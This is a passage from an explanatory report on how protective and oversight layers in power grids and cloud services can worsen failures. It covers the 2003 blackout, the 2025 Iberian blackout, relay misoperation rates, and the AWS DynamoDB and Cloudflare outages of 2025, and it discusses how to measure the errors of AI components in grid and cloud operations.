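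Meanwhile, the operators received warnings by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the substation and got the same answer. A minute later AEP decided to treat its own relay data as a "fluke". The lack of alarms at FirstEnergy had apparently led AEP to doubt a correct measurement. A nuclear plant operator called three times about voltage spikes, and FirstEnergy's staff concluded that the problem must be on somebody else's system. Experiments have found that operators of other automated systems place similar trust in them.

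GE, which made the software, needed about eight weeks to find the fault. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes it as a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. Two processes gained write access to the same data at once and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The window for this was a few milliseconds, and GE's engineers could reproduce it only by inserting delays into the program. The company said its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the fault, and it sent a patch to over 100 utilities. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, said that the makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on robust software.

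The silent alarms' contribution to the blackout is debatable. GE (2004) objected to reports that blamed its software, and pointed out that accurate information was still available at monitoring points. The Task Force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy. The three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they failed, so they were not overloaded. They failed because trees had grown into the space beneath them, and FirstEnergy's inspection flights in 2001 and 2002 had recorded many trees that needed cutting. The blackout only partly fits normal accident theory, because nobody could have foreseen the combination of faults, but the trees were a known hazard that was cheap to fix.

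Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour's warning. The Task Force's modelling suggests that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected might have prevented the cascade. That is about an eighth of what FirstEnergy was supplying at the time. Operators had the authority to do this but rarely had reason to, and it is hard to say whether better-informed operators would have blacked out part of Cleveland in time.

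### A backup relay that mistook load for a fault

A protective relay can disconnect a fault, such as a short circuit, in less than a tenth of a second. No operator could react that fast, and a fault left connected can melt a conductor or damage a generator.

The impedance relay, the most common protective relay on transmission lines, divides voltage by current (Z = V/I). In a short circuit, current rises sharply and voltage drops, so Z falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is. Z therefore shows roughly how far away the fault is, and engineers set the relay to respond in three zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line, and the relay trips immediately for faults there. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end of the line and has a short delay. Zone 3 is a backup that reaches well beyond the line, with a delay of one or two seconds to give the relays nearest the fault time to clear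 it.

Heavy load also lowers Z. If the current on a line doubles while the voltage falls to 90% of normal, Z drops to 45% of its usual value, and a zone 3 relay with a long reach may trip. This happened on the Sammis–Star line at 16:05:57. The line had no fault, but it was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, and the relay disconnected it as its settings required. Other lines picked up the load, and over the next five minutes another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way, some of them on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach as far as a zone 3 relay.

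An overloaded line can stay in service for some time. One smaller Ohio line carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it failed. The Task Force estimated that without these relay operations the grid might have held together for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut demand. It concluded that the relays greatly expanded the blackout and sped it up, but did not cause it. This is the event's clearest case of an oversight layer that worked as set and made the failure worse. The hazard was known, since many regions of the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 relays on their largest lines.

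Relays also helped to stop the cascade. Those on several long lines in Pennsylvania opened quickly and separated the collapsing area from the rest of the eastern grid, which was not seriously affected. Most of New England stayed energised, partly because automatic devices there cut some demand to match the remaining supply. Generators that disconnected themselves avoided damage and were available for the restart, but some disconnected too early. Some had relays that tripped at 90% of normal voltage or higher, although the Task Force thought that no such setting should be above 80%. Many others tripped at levels that nobody had coordinated with the automatic cuts in demand, which undermined those cuts by leaving less generation to meet the remaining demand.

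### Defects that wait for a bad day

Unlike the relay on the Sammis–Star line, some relays are defective. Engineers may not find out for years, because relays are idle nearly all the time and an idle relay looks the same whether or not it has a defect. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, a study from Virginia Tech, defines a hidden failure as one that stays undetected until another event on the system uncovers it. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) similarly describe a defect that lies dormant until operating conditions become abnormal. For example, if an engineer sets a relay to reach too far, the mistake does no harm until a nearby line fails and its load shifts. The relay then disconnects a second, healthy line. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warn that losing several neighbouring components in this way greatly increases the likelihood of a cascade.

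A grid with such hidden defects can look healthy because minor faults rarely expose them. Suppose one relay in 100 has a defect that makes it trip wrongly when a disturbance reaches it. The chance of at least one wrong trip among n disturbed relays is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 4% for a minor fault that disturbs four relays and 63% for a disturbance that reaches 100. A wrong trip enlarges the disturbance, which then reaches more relays. If an engineer has copied the same wrong setting to many relays, they will trip wrongly together, so such events will be rarer but worse.

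How often this happens in practice is less certain. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, an article by engineers at Virginia Tech and Cornell, reports that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of major disturbances from 1984 to 1988. That figure does not show how often relays failed, because their job is to respond to disturbances and they would be expected to feature in most large ones. The data are also old. Bach and Henneaux (2024) note that most models of unwanted trips assume electromechanical relays, which utilities have been replacing. Digital relays can test their own circuits, which should reveal broken parts, but a self-test cannot detect that an engineer entered the wrong setting. Probably the safest claim is Phadke's more modest one, in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*, that hidden failures are rare but can have catastrophic effects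 when the grid is under stress.

Designers of protection systems have traditionally preferred unwanted trips to missed faults, because a missed fault can destroy expensive equipment, whereas an unwanted trip usually does little harm on a grid with spare capacity. This preference benefits the equipment's owner, but when the grid has no spare capacity, the harm from an unwanted trip falls on everyone else connected to the grid.

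### Voltage and disconnections in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The trade publication Digital Substation reports a loss of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, together about half the 2003 figure. The cascade took around 90 seconds, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A panel of 49 experts published its final report the following March through the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026).

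In Spain the voltage was too high, whereas in Ohio it had been too low. Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage, but many power plants can absorb the surplus. When a plant disconnects to protect itself from high voltage, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output, now lightly loaded, tend to raise the voltage further. The next plant then reaches its own limit and disconnects too.

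According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, manufacturers' data showed that many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, tripped on high voltage at times on the day of the blackout. Small solar installations were sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid was within its acceptable range. A grid operator watching transmission voltages could therefore have seen nothing wrong while protective devices on rooftops were already disconnecting solar generation.

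The panel names protective disconnections as one cause among several, along with oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing voltage regulation practices, rapid reductions in plants' output, and an uneven ability to stabilise the grid. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel considered the system's inability to control high voltage a "key" factor. The blackout had already started an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Digital Substation reads the report as finding a systemic failure of voltage management, not a problem with any one technology. That seems right for the protective devices as well. They spread the disturbance, but most would not have tripped if the voltage had stayed under control, and plants that stayed connected might have been damaged.

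Electrical protection at large data centres, which run much of the world's AI, can also disrupt the grid. When the grid's voltage is disturbed, the data centres can switch to their own backup power, which protects their computers but suddenly leaves the grid with more generation than it needs. The American Public Power Association reports that data centres twice dropped more than 1,000 MW of demand in 2025, and more than 100 MW on many other occasions. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, describes a loss of 3,000 MW within seconds in 2026 on the PJM grid in the eastern United States, and expects mandatory rules that keep data centres connected through brief disturbances.

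### How often relays are wrong

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has utilities report every misoperation. The term covers relays that fail to trip, trip too late or trip when they should not. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, defines the misoperation rate in its *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) as the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations. NERC tracks this rate for each region, and its 2025 *State of Reliability* report named misoperations as an area of concern. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2026 edition, NERC found that the grid as a whole continued to perform reliably in 2025.

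WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the western region in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% in a Midwestern region in 2024, the lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

Broken hardware caused a minority of the western misoperations. Of the 53, incorrect settings caused 17, relay failures 11 and mistakes by personnel 10. The other 15 had various causes, some of which may also have been faulty equipment. Perfectly reliable relays would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the misoperations, while at least half came from incorrect settings or mistakes by personnel. Only six of the 53 were trips that failed or came too late, and nearly all the rest were unneeded trips. These figures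 are a small sample, covering three months in one region, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found the same pattern in NERC's wider data, with unnecessary trips by far the largest category. It also linked a significant number of misoperations to microprocessor relays, so newer technology has not removed the problem.

Overall, the relays are clearly worth having. In that quarter they operated correctly roughly 20 times for every misoperation, and many of those correct operations cleared a fault that could have destroyed equipment or spread. But the misoperation rate has two weaknesses as a measure of risk. It gives an unneeded trip on a mild spring day the same weight as the loss of the Sammis–Star line. And because hidden failures appear mostly when the grid is under stress, a rate from ordinary months may be a poor guide to how relays will perform then.

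Comparing relays with no relays also doesn't answer the harder question of how many layers of relays to have. The trips that spread the 2003 cascade came mostly from zone 3, the backup layer. A backup helps only when the first relay fails, which is rare, but it can trip wrongly whenever the load is high. To judge a backup layer, engineers would need to compare the number of faults it cleared that the primary relays had missed with the number of its unneeded trips. An overall rate cannot provide these counts, although the reports behind it might.

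### Counting the errors of AI components

To calculate a comparable rate for AI, utilities would first have to agree on what counts as an operation. For a tool like the one CAISO uses to review outage requests, each request reviewed could count as one. At 500 requests a night, such a tool would perform 45,000 operations in 90 days, far more than the western region's relays perform in a quarter.

An AI tool's wrong verdicts would be much harder to identify than a relay's errors. When a relay trips, engineers can usually tell from recordings whether there was a fault, and a relay that fails to trip leaves a fault burning. If an AI tool overlooks a risky outage request, the grid will usually have enough spare capacity to get through the day, and nobody will learn of the mistake. To find such mistakes, analysts would have to review a random sample of the requests the tool did not flag, without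 being told the tool had passed them. They would also need a written standard for a correct verdict, fixed in advance, or they would tend to accept whatever the tool had suggested.

It is also hard to measure the error rate of a tool that rarely acts. If an AI assistant for emergencies makes 100 recommendations and 4 are wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to nearly 10%. A relay can keep the same settings for years while its record builds up, but a supplier may replace an AI model after a few months, and the old record may not apply to the new version. Utilities could pool their results if they used the same model in the same way, or they could test each new version on a set of past emergencies before using it. Testing is quicker, but it covers only the kinds of emergency that have already happened.

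Each count would depend on records of what data the component received, which version was running, what it recommended and what the operator then did. An expert whom Wilden cites said that most utilities could not reconstruct this information. Records can be poor even for conventional equipment. Investigators received no useful information about the cause for 40% of the generators that went offline in 2003. Utilities have reported relay misoperations for years, but *2024 Misoperations Report Highlights and Trends* (Hanson, 2025) lists making sure that the data are complete as the first task of a NERC team working on them.

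Causes would need categories too. Some could carry over from relays, such as wrong settings, failed hardware and staff mistakes. Stale input data and an outdated grid model are easy to add. But when an AI model gives bad advice based on good data, there may be no setting to correct, and recording only that the model was wrong explains about as little as recording that a relay tripped. An investigator could at least record whether the same input produces the same error again, and whether the next version of the model also makes it.

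Finally, reporting would have to be compulsory. The Task Force's top recommendation in 2004 was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Such rules were recently extended to new technology through a standard for solar plants, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through inverters. NERC (2026) calls it somewhat analogous to the standard on relay misoperations. The first draft won only 21% of the vote in April 2024, and the standard took effect in October 2026. A utility could replace its AI model several times in those two and a half years, so a standard for AI would have to apply to the job a component does, such as reviewing outages, whichever model does it.

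## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers lost their connection to DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, in the Northern Virginia region. InfoQ (2025) calls this region AWS's most popular. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and some customers had problems until 14:20 the next day. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services affected.

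A fault in the software that maintained the database's internet address caused the outage. The software erased the address and then could not restore it. It was conventional automation with no AI, and most of the parts involved were there to keep the service available. The main source is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

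### How AWS kept the address up to date

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names that people and programs use for internet services into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. In each region, DynamoDB's name translates to the address of one of hundreds of load balancers, machines that each spread incoming requests over hundreds of servers. The correct addresses change whenever AWS adds servers, hardware fails or traffic shifts, so software does nearly all the updating.

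One program, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a text file that lists which of them should receive traffic and in what proportion. A second program, the Enactor, reads the latest plan and applies it in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in three separate groups of data centres, so losing one group would not stop the updates.

The engineers had added several other protections:

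- Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the last one applied.
- An Enactor must hold a lock to change an address, so that only one changes it at a time. The others wait and try again.
- After applying a plan, an Enactor deletes much older ones, because Route 53 could otherwise run out of room for records.
- Each update also saves a pointer to the plan that was active until then, so that an operator can quickly go back to it.
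- Route 53 carries out all the changes in an update or none of them, so a failure halfway cannot leave a mixture of old and new.

### How the Enactors deleted the plan in use

The fault was a race condition, like the one that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. With plan numbers invented for illustration, events happened in this order:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, which it is.
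2. A tries to update the addresses but finds the lock taken. It waits, tries again and fails again, several times in a row.
3. The Planner meanwhile writes dozens of newer plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 everywhere and begins deleting old plans.
4. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its check is long out of date, and it does not repeat it.
5. B's clean-up finds plan 110, which is far older than plan 145, and deletes it. Since plan 110 is now the plan in use, the main address record is left empty.

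The next update should soon have repaired this. But each update had to save a pointer to the previously active plan, and that plan no longer existed. The code could not handle a missing plan, so that step failed. Route 53 accepts all of an update or none of it, so it rejected the new addresses too. All three Enactors were stuck. Howard said that without this second fault, the outage would still have been very large, but AWS would have recovered quickly.

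Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog on software failures, identifies five reliability mechanisms in this chain: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing update and the rollback pointer. According to Kazuya's transcript, two Enactors could safely have done the same work at the same time without the lock. The engineers added it because they found it easier to reason about changes made one after another, but waiting for the lock put Enactor A so far behind.

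The outage fits normal accident theory better than the 2003 blackout does. Several individually harmless events combined in a way the engineers had not foreseen, and protective parts did much of the damage while working as designed. However, programmers have long known that a check can go out of date before the program acts on it, and repeating the check at the moment the program wrote its changes would probably have prevented the outage. Timing errors are also fairly common in cloud systems. In a study of Microsoft's Azure that Mytton cites, they made up 13% of the software bugs behind incidents, and many were conflicts over shared data.

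Small changes to the code, made after the original design, introduced the race condition, so a more careful design review would not have found it. After the outage, the engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach, and used a program to search it for violations of stated rules. The program found none in the original design. Before the outage, AWS used such models for other parts of DynamoDB but had none for this one.

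Outsiders cannot fully judge how foreseeable the fault was. Computer Enhance complains that the hour-long talk spent only twelve seconds on the bug. Howard explained that the "unusually high delays" in AWS's written summary referred to one Enactor repeatedly failing to acquire the contested lock, but did not explain why it kept failing.

### Too many alarms and too few tools

The team responsible for DynamoDB's addresses received hundreds of alarms, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had none in 2003. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but nobody noticed it among the others, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to sort through them all. Howard traced the excess to earlier incident reviews, in which adding another alarm had been a very common remedy. Each alarm may have been sensible for the incident that prompted it, but in a large outage they all go off together.

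By 00:38, 50 minutes after the outage began, the engineers knew the problem was in DNS. They had practised for cases in which the automation could not make progress, but many of their repair tools worked through the Enactor, the part that had broken. They restored some internal tools by 01:15 and the correct addresses at 02:25. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, because computers store the result of an address lookup for a while, even when the lookup finds no address.

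The records were also hard to read because the engineers had labelled every plan with a long random identifier. Such identifiers are convenient for software, but the engineers now had to compare them by eye in the middle of the night. Howard said the labels were technically the right decision, but one made without considering the people who would have to debug the system.

### Eleven more hours

DynamoDB was back in less than three hours, but about four-fifths of the disruption came afterwards, while other systems tried to recover.

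| Pacific time | What went wrong | Protective machinery involved |
|---|---|---|
| 23:48–02:40 | Customers cannot find DynamoDB's address | Spare Enactors, lock, clean-up, rollback pointer, all-or-nothing updates |
| 02:25–05:28 | The system that manages physical servers cannot clear its backlog | Time limits on server leases, automatic retries |
| 05:28–10:36 | New virtual servers start, but many wait for a network connection | None directly; the backlog came from the previous phase |
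| 05:30–14:09 | Load balancers lose working capacity | Health checks, automatic failover between zones |
| 11:23–13:50 | Engineers gradually lift limits on new requests | The limits themselves, which had protected the recovery |

The server manager is part of EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. It holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes by checking the machine's state. The lease ensures that commands such as a shutdown take proper effect, and EC2 will not start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the first phase. Virtual servers already running were unaffected.

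At 02:25 the manager started renewing leases across the whole region at once. It had so many machines to cover that leases timed out before it could finish setting them up, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 04:14 and began selectively restarting the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. The manager had restored all leases by 05:28.

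Each new virtual server then needed its network settings, but another system had an hours-long backlog of these to send. AWS's network load balancers run health checks on their own nodes and the servers behind them, and stop sending traffic to any that seem to have failed. Some new servers entered service before their network settings arrived, so the checks alternated between failing and passing even where the equipment was healthy, and the system repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back.

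This switching overloaded the health-check system, which slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. This was a large-scale false trip, with an effect similar to that of the relays in Ohio. Customers got connection errors wherever the remaining capacity could not carry the load. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which restored the capacity and stopped the errors. They turned it back on at 14:09, after EC2 had recovered.

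Smaller safeguards also failed. AWS's support site moved to another region during the first phase, as designed, but a system that looks up account details then began returning invalid answers. Engineers had built the site to bypass that system only if it failed to respond, so the site acted on the invalid answers and locked legitimate customers out of their support cases. In Redshift, a data analysis service, automation tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but no replacements could start, and the attempt left customers' clusters unusable. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 04:05 on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of the event.

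### Metastable failures

The server manager stayed broken for hours after its original problem had gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for such cases. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues) defines a metastable failure as a self-sustaining congestive collapse, in which a temporary stress degrades a system that then does not recover when the stress ends.

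*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which retries sustain an overload. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other programs cuts its capacity to 600. Clients resend requests that go unanswered for too long, which raises the load to 1,400 a second. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The service wastes much of its work on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, and those senders try again, so the overload continues.

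Retrying is a sensible protection when a single message gets lost. Whether it is dangerous depends on how much spare capacity the service has. Huang and colleagues show that a system always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below

normal capacity ÷ (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity),

where both terms in brackets are factors that describe the feedback alone. If each client retries at most once, the load can double. Assuming no lasting loss of capacity, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 requests a second, so the service in the example was vulnerable at 700 even on a day when everything worked. Allowing two retries lowers the threshold to 333, and unlimited retries leave no safe load at all. Operators often run systems above the threshold knowingly, because staying below it means paying for servers that are idle most of the time.

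Once a system is in this state, repairing the original fault does not help. Someone has to reduce the load, add capacity or weaken the feedback. AWS's engineers reduced the load by limiting incoming work and emptying the queues. The load balancers' health checks had a similar feedback loop, in which unstable results led to more checks and slowed them down.

The stuck Enactors are a less obvious case of metastable failure, since they were not overloaded. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work defined the problem too narrowly and that some metastable failures do not show up as overload. Its broader description, self-sustaining bad behaviour in the absence of adverse conditions, might include the Enactors, although they were only stuck and nothing there was getting worse.

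According to Isaacs and colleagues, engineers cannot feasibly find these failures in advance through testing alone unless they first narrow down the huge number of conditions to test.

### Fixes that simplify and fixes that add layers

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region at 05:38 on 20 October, before its engineers knew exactly what the race condition was. They had validated a fix by 22 October, and installed it in the first region by 24 October and in every region by 28 October.

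| Change | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| Turn off the address automation until it is fixed | Simplifies, but only for some days |
| Correct the race | Changes existing code and adds no layer |
| Add protections against applying a wrong plan | Adds a layer |
| Limit how much capacity one load balancer can lose when failed health checks cause a zone failover | Adds a layer that restrains another layer |
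| Limit incoming work according to the length of the queue | Refines an existing layer |
| Test the server manager's recovery regularly | Adds work for engineers but nothing to the running system |
| Divide DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own address and address automation | Reduces what the parts share but increases their number |

None of these permanently removes a protection. The limit on health checks is probably the best of the added layers, because it only has to track how much capacity has already been removed, not judge which equipment is healthy. It still trades false trips against missed detections. Suppose, with invented figures, that a zone with a third of the capacity really fails and the limit is 20%. About 13% of the original capacity is then dead but still receiving traffic, and roughly one request in six goes to it until somebody intervenes. That would be unpleasant,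 but less so than losing a third of a healthy system to a faulty check at a busy time.

AWS had already planned the cells before the outage. A fault in one cell's addresses would affect only the customers in that cell. Howard acknowledged the drawback that more complex systems tend to fail more often, so a company may be choosing between many small outages and a few large ones.

With the automation off, DynamoDB ran on frozen address plans for four to eight days, depending on the region. AWS could freeze the plans because it adds capacity well before it needs it. According to Kazuya's transcript, most new plans came from changes in capacity or shifts in traffic that did not have to happen quickly, and the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had produced fewer plans. Much of the system's speed was therefore unnecessary on an ordinary day, though it matters when part of a zone fails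 and traffic has to leave at once.

One possible simplification is to send routine changes through a process that takes hours and keep a fast one for emergencies. Howard had not settled on this, because engineers can't be sure that a rarely used emergency process will work, a weakness that protective relays share.

### What studies of many outages add

Studies of larger samples had already found most elements of the October outage, so it may not have been a freak event. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 news stories and company reports to examine 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, and asked why services with so much redundancy still failed. It concluded that redundancy works only if the failure is detected, the switch to the backup succeeds, and the backup itself is sound. It found outages caused by failures at each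 of these points, including identical software errors in the main and backup machines.

Gunawi and colleagues also describe "recovery storms", in which automatic recovery creates so much traffic that it causes further failures and further recovery. In one, storage servers kept searching for room for new copies of their data when there was none to be found. The study shows that protective systems fail in these ways, but not how often, because the researchers do not count how many of the 597 outages involved failed recovery, and the cause of 355 was unknown.

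Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found about 20, at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and in more than half the engineers recovered by reducing the load directly. Although few, these failures account for at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade, including one on 20 September 2015. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a DynamoDB failure on that date. Some of the classifications are uncertain because many incident reports lacked the necessary detail.

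The VOID (2024), which maintains a public database of software incident reports, examined the role of automation in incidents. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) describes a search of more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm". The search found 459 matches, which closer reading reduced to 189. People had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents involving automation. Automation often had several roles in the same incident, for example detecting a problem and then making it harder to fix.

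The 75% figure suggests that once automation is part of a public incident, operators should expect to need their own skills and tools. It does not mean that automation fails three times out of four, because when automation deals with a fault by itself, there is usually no incident and nobody writes a report. Nash connects this need for human skill with an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be, because the operator is left with the cases the system's designers did not foresee.

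*Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (Aldea, 2025), a newer study of the same database, covers 348 reports and traces more than half of the incidents to software changes. Upgrades were also the most common known cause in Gunawi and colleagues' sample. The Enactor fits this pattern, since its design was sound until engineers changed the code. A protection can therefore become dangerous years after it passed its tests.

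All four studies start from outages, so they leave out the times when a spare server or a retry prevented one. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an incident has broad and significant effects on customers. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services, unlike cars, have no standard evaluation of reliability. There is also no cloud equivalent of the misoperation rate for relays. The studies make a good case that protective automation contributes to many of the worst outages, but they can't show whether services would fail less with fewer protections.

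### What carries over to AI components

An AI agent in the Enactor's place could also act on stale checks, and the problem might be worse. A language model may take minutes to read the state of a system, reason about it and act, and the state can change in the meantime. Human approval leaves a similar gap, because an operator approves a change based on the system's state when the request appeared. In both cases, the software that makes the change can recheck the state in the same step and reject the change if anything relevant is different. This check does not depend on how the AI reached its decision.

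The same is true of a limit on how much capacity a component may remove and of a switch that freezes the system in its last good state. Engineers can put these around a component whose behaviour they can't predict. Formal modelling applies only partly, because nobody can write down a language model's behaviour as a short set of rules. But a modeller can assume that it might produce any plan, and check whether the locks, clean-up and rollback around it remain safe.

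Recovery tools need particular care. AWS's engineers could not use many of theirs because the tools depended on the Enactor. An AI repair agent might run on the cloud it repairs, and could then be unavailable during the kind of outage a company bought it to fix.

After the outage, AWS engineers used the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q, to help build the formal model, compare it with the code that had been running, and search megabytes of logs from three systems. Howard found it very useful, partly because it does not get tired and skip lines. But it identified a failure at 23:49:33 as the first one, although customers had lost the database more than a minute earlier. The engineers recognised that this failure was an effect of the fault because they already knew when the outage began.

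## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A month after the Amazon outage, a faulty data file for an AI component at Cloudflare disrupted a large part of the web. When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, the request first reaches a nearby Cloudflare server, which answers it from a stored copy, blocks it as an attack or passes it on to the website's own servers. Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025).

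One of these services, Bot Management, tries to distinguish automated programs from people. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a program, and customers write rules about which scores to block. The model bases its score on traits of the request, called features, and a file lists which ones to use. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because the people who run malicious bots keep changing tactics. Bot Management is an oversight layer that contains AI, unlike the alarms, relays and address software in the earlier cases.

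### How a longer file stopped the traffic

Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the outage the same day. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, its engineers changed the permissions in the database that produces the feature file so that each query would run under its user's own account instead of a shared one. This was partly to prevent one user's bad query from affecting others. The change also made a second set of tables visible to the query that builds the file. That query named a table but not the database it was in, so it now returned duplicate rows.

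The software that handles web traffic reserved memory for at most 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. Engineers had set this limit partly to stop the filter from using too much memory. The new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the number of features.

The newer version of the traffic software detected that the file was too long but had no code to handle that error, so it crashed. Visitors began to see error pages at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

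Cloudflare was still moving customers from an older version of the software to the newer one. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors, while other websites were unaffected. This did less damage than a crash, but a wrong score without an error message can be harder to notice. If the default had been the highest score instead of zero, the filter would have let bots through while appearing to work.

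The outage partly fits normal accident theory. The permission change, the loosely written query and the memory limit were each harmless alone, and two of them were meant to protect the system. But the remedy was the ordinary practice of checking a new file before using it and keeping the old one if the new one is bad. Cloudflare had trusted files that its own systems generated more than files from customers, and has since promised to check both the same way.

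### Two hours of looking in the wrong places

An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, and staff had opened an incident call by 11:35. They were not confident that the feature file was the cause until 13:37.

One reason was that the fault came and went. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution. This limited how much of the database changed at once, but every file the database produced still went to the entire network. The query ran every five minutes. When it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, it produced a bad file and the network failed, then recovered once a later run produced a good one. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the company, describes services that could work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work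 again at 11:45.

Internal errors rarely behave like this, so staff suspected an attack, especially as there had recently been a series of very large ones. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page went down too. The page runs entirely on other companies' equipment, so a shared technical fault seemed unlikely, and some staff thought an attacker might be targeting both systems. Separating the status page from the network was good design, but it also made the coincidence more misleading.

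Staff also began by treating a symptom. Workers KV, a data store that depends on the traffic software, was the first service to show trouble, and they tried to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 they switched Workers KV and Access, a login service, to an earlier version of the traffic software, which reduced the harm. Running two versions gave Cloudflare some useful diversity, but it had both only because it had not finished replacing one with the other.

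Other oversight layers made the outage worse. Debugging tools attached extra information to each unhandled error, and the errors were so numerous that this used a lot of processor time and slowed the remaining traffic. Customers had to log in to a dashboard to change their settings, and the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check for whether a visitor is human. Turnstile had also failed, so anyone not already logged in was locked out. After the main fix, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30.

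Cloudflare's employees had similar trouble. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that its security systems kept staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems depended on services that were down. The company does not estimate how long each obstacle delayed staff. They probably lost the most time wrongly suspecting an attack and searching around Workers KV, since the repair took less than an hour once they knew which file was bad.

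### How far AI was involved

The zero scores came from software that could not load the model's inputs properly, not from errors in how the model classified traffic. A more accurate model would have failed in the same way, and testing how well the model recognised bots would not have revealed the problem.

AI contributed less directly. The behaviour of a learned component depends on data as well as code, and the data may need frequent updates. Cloudflare releases new code in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and can automatically reverse a release if it detects a problem. The feature file skipped these stages, although it could stop traffic just as bad code could. Organisations that add AI components will probably have more such files, and their engineers may think of them as mere data.

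However, defences against attackers often need fast updates whether or not they use AI. When CrowdStrike, another security company, had a failure, its arrangement was almost the reverse of Cloudflare's. It released its AI models slowly and in stages, but did not do the same for a file of ordinary detection rules.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

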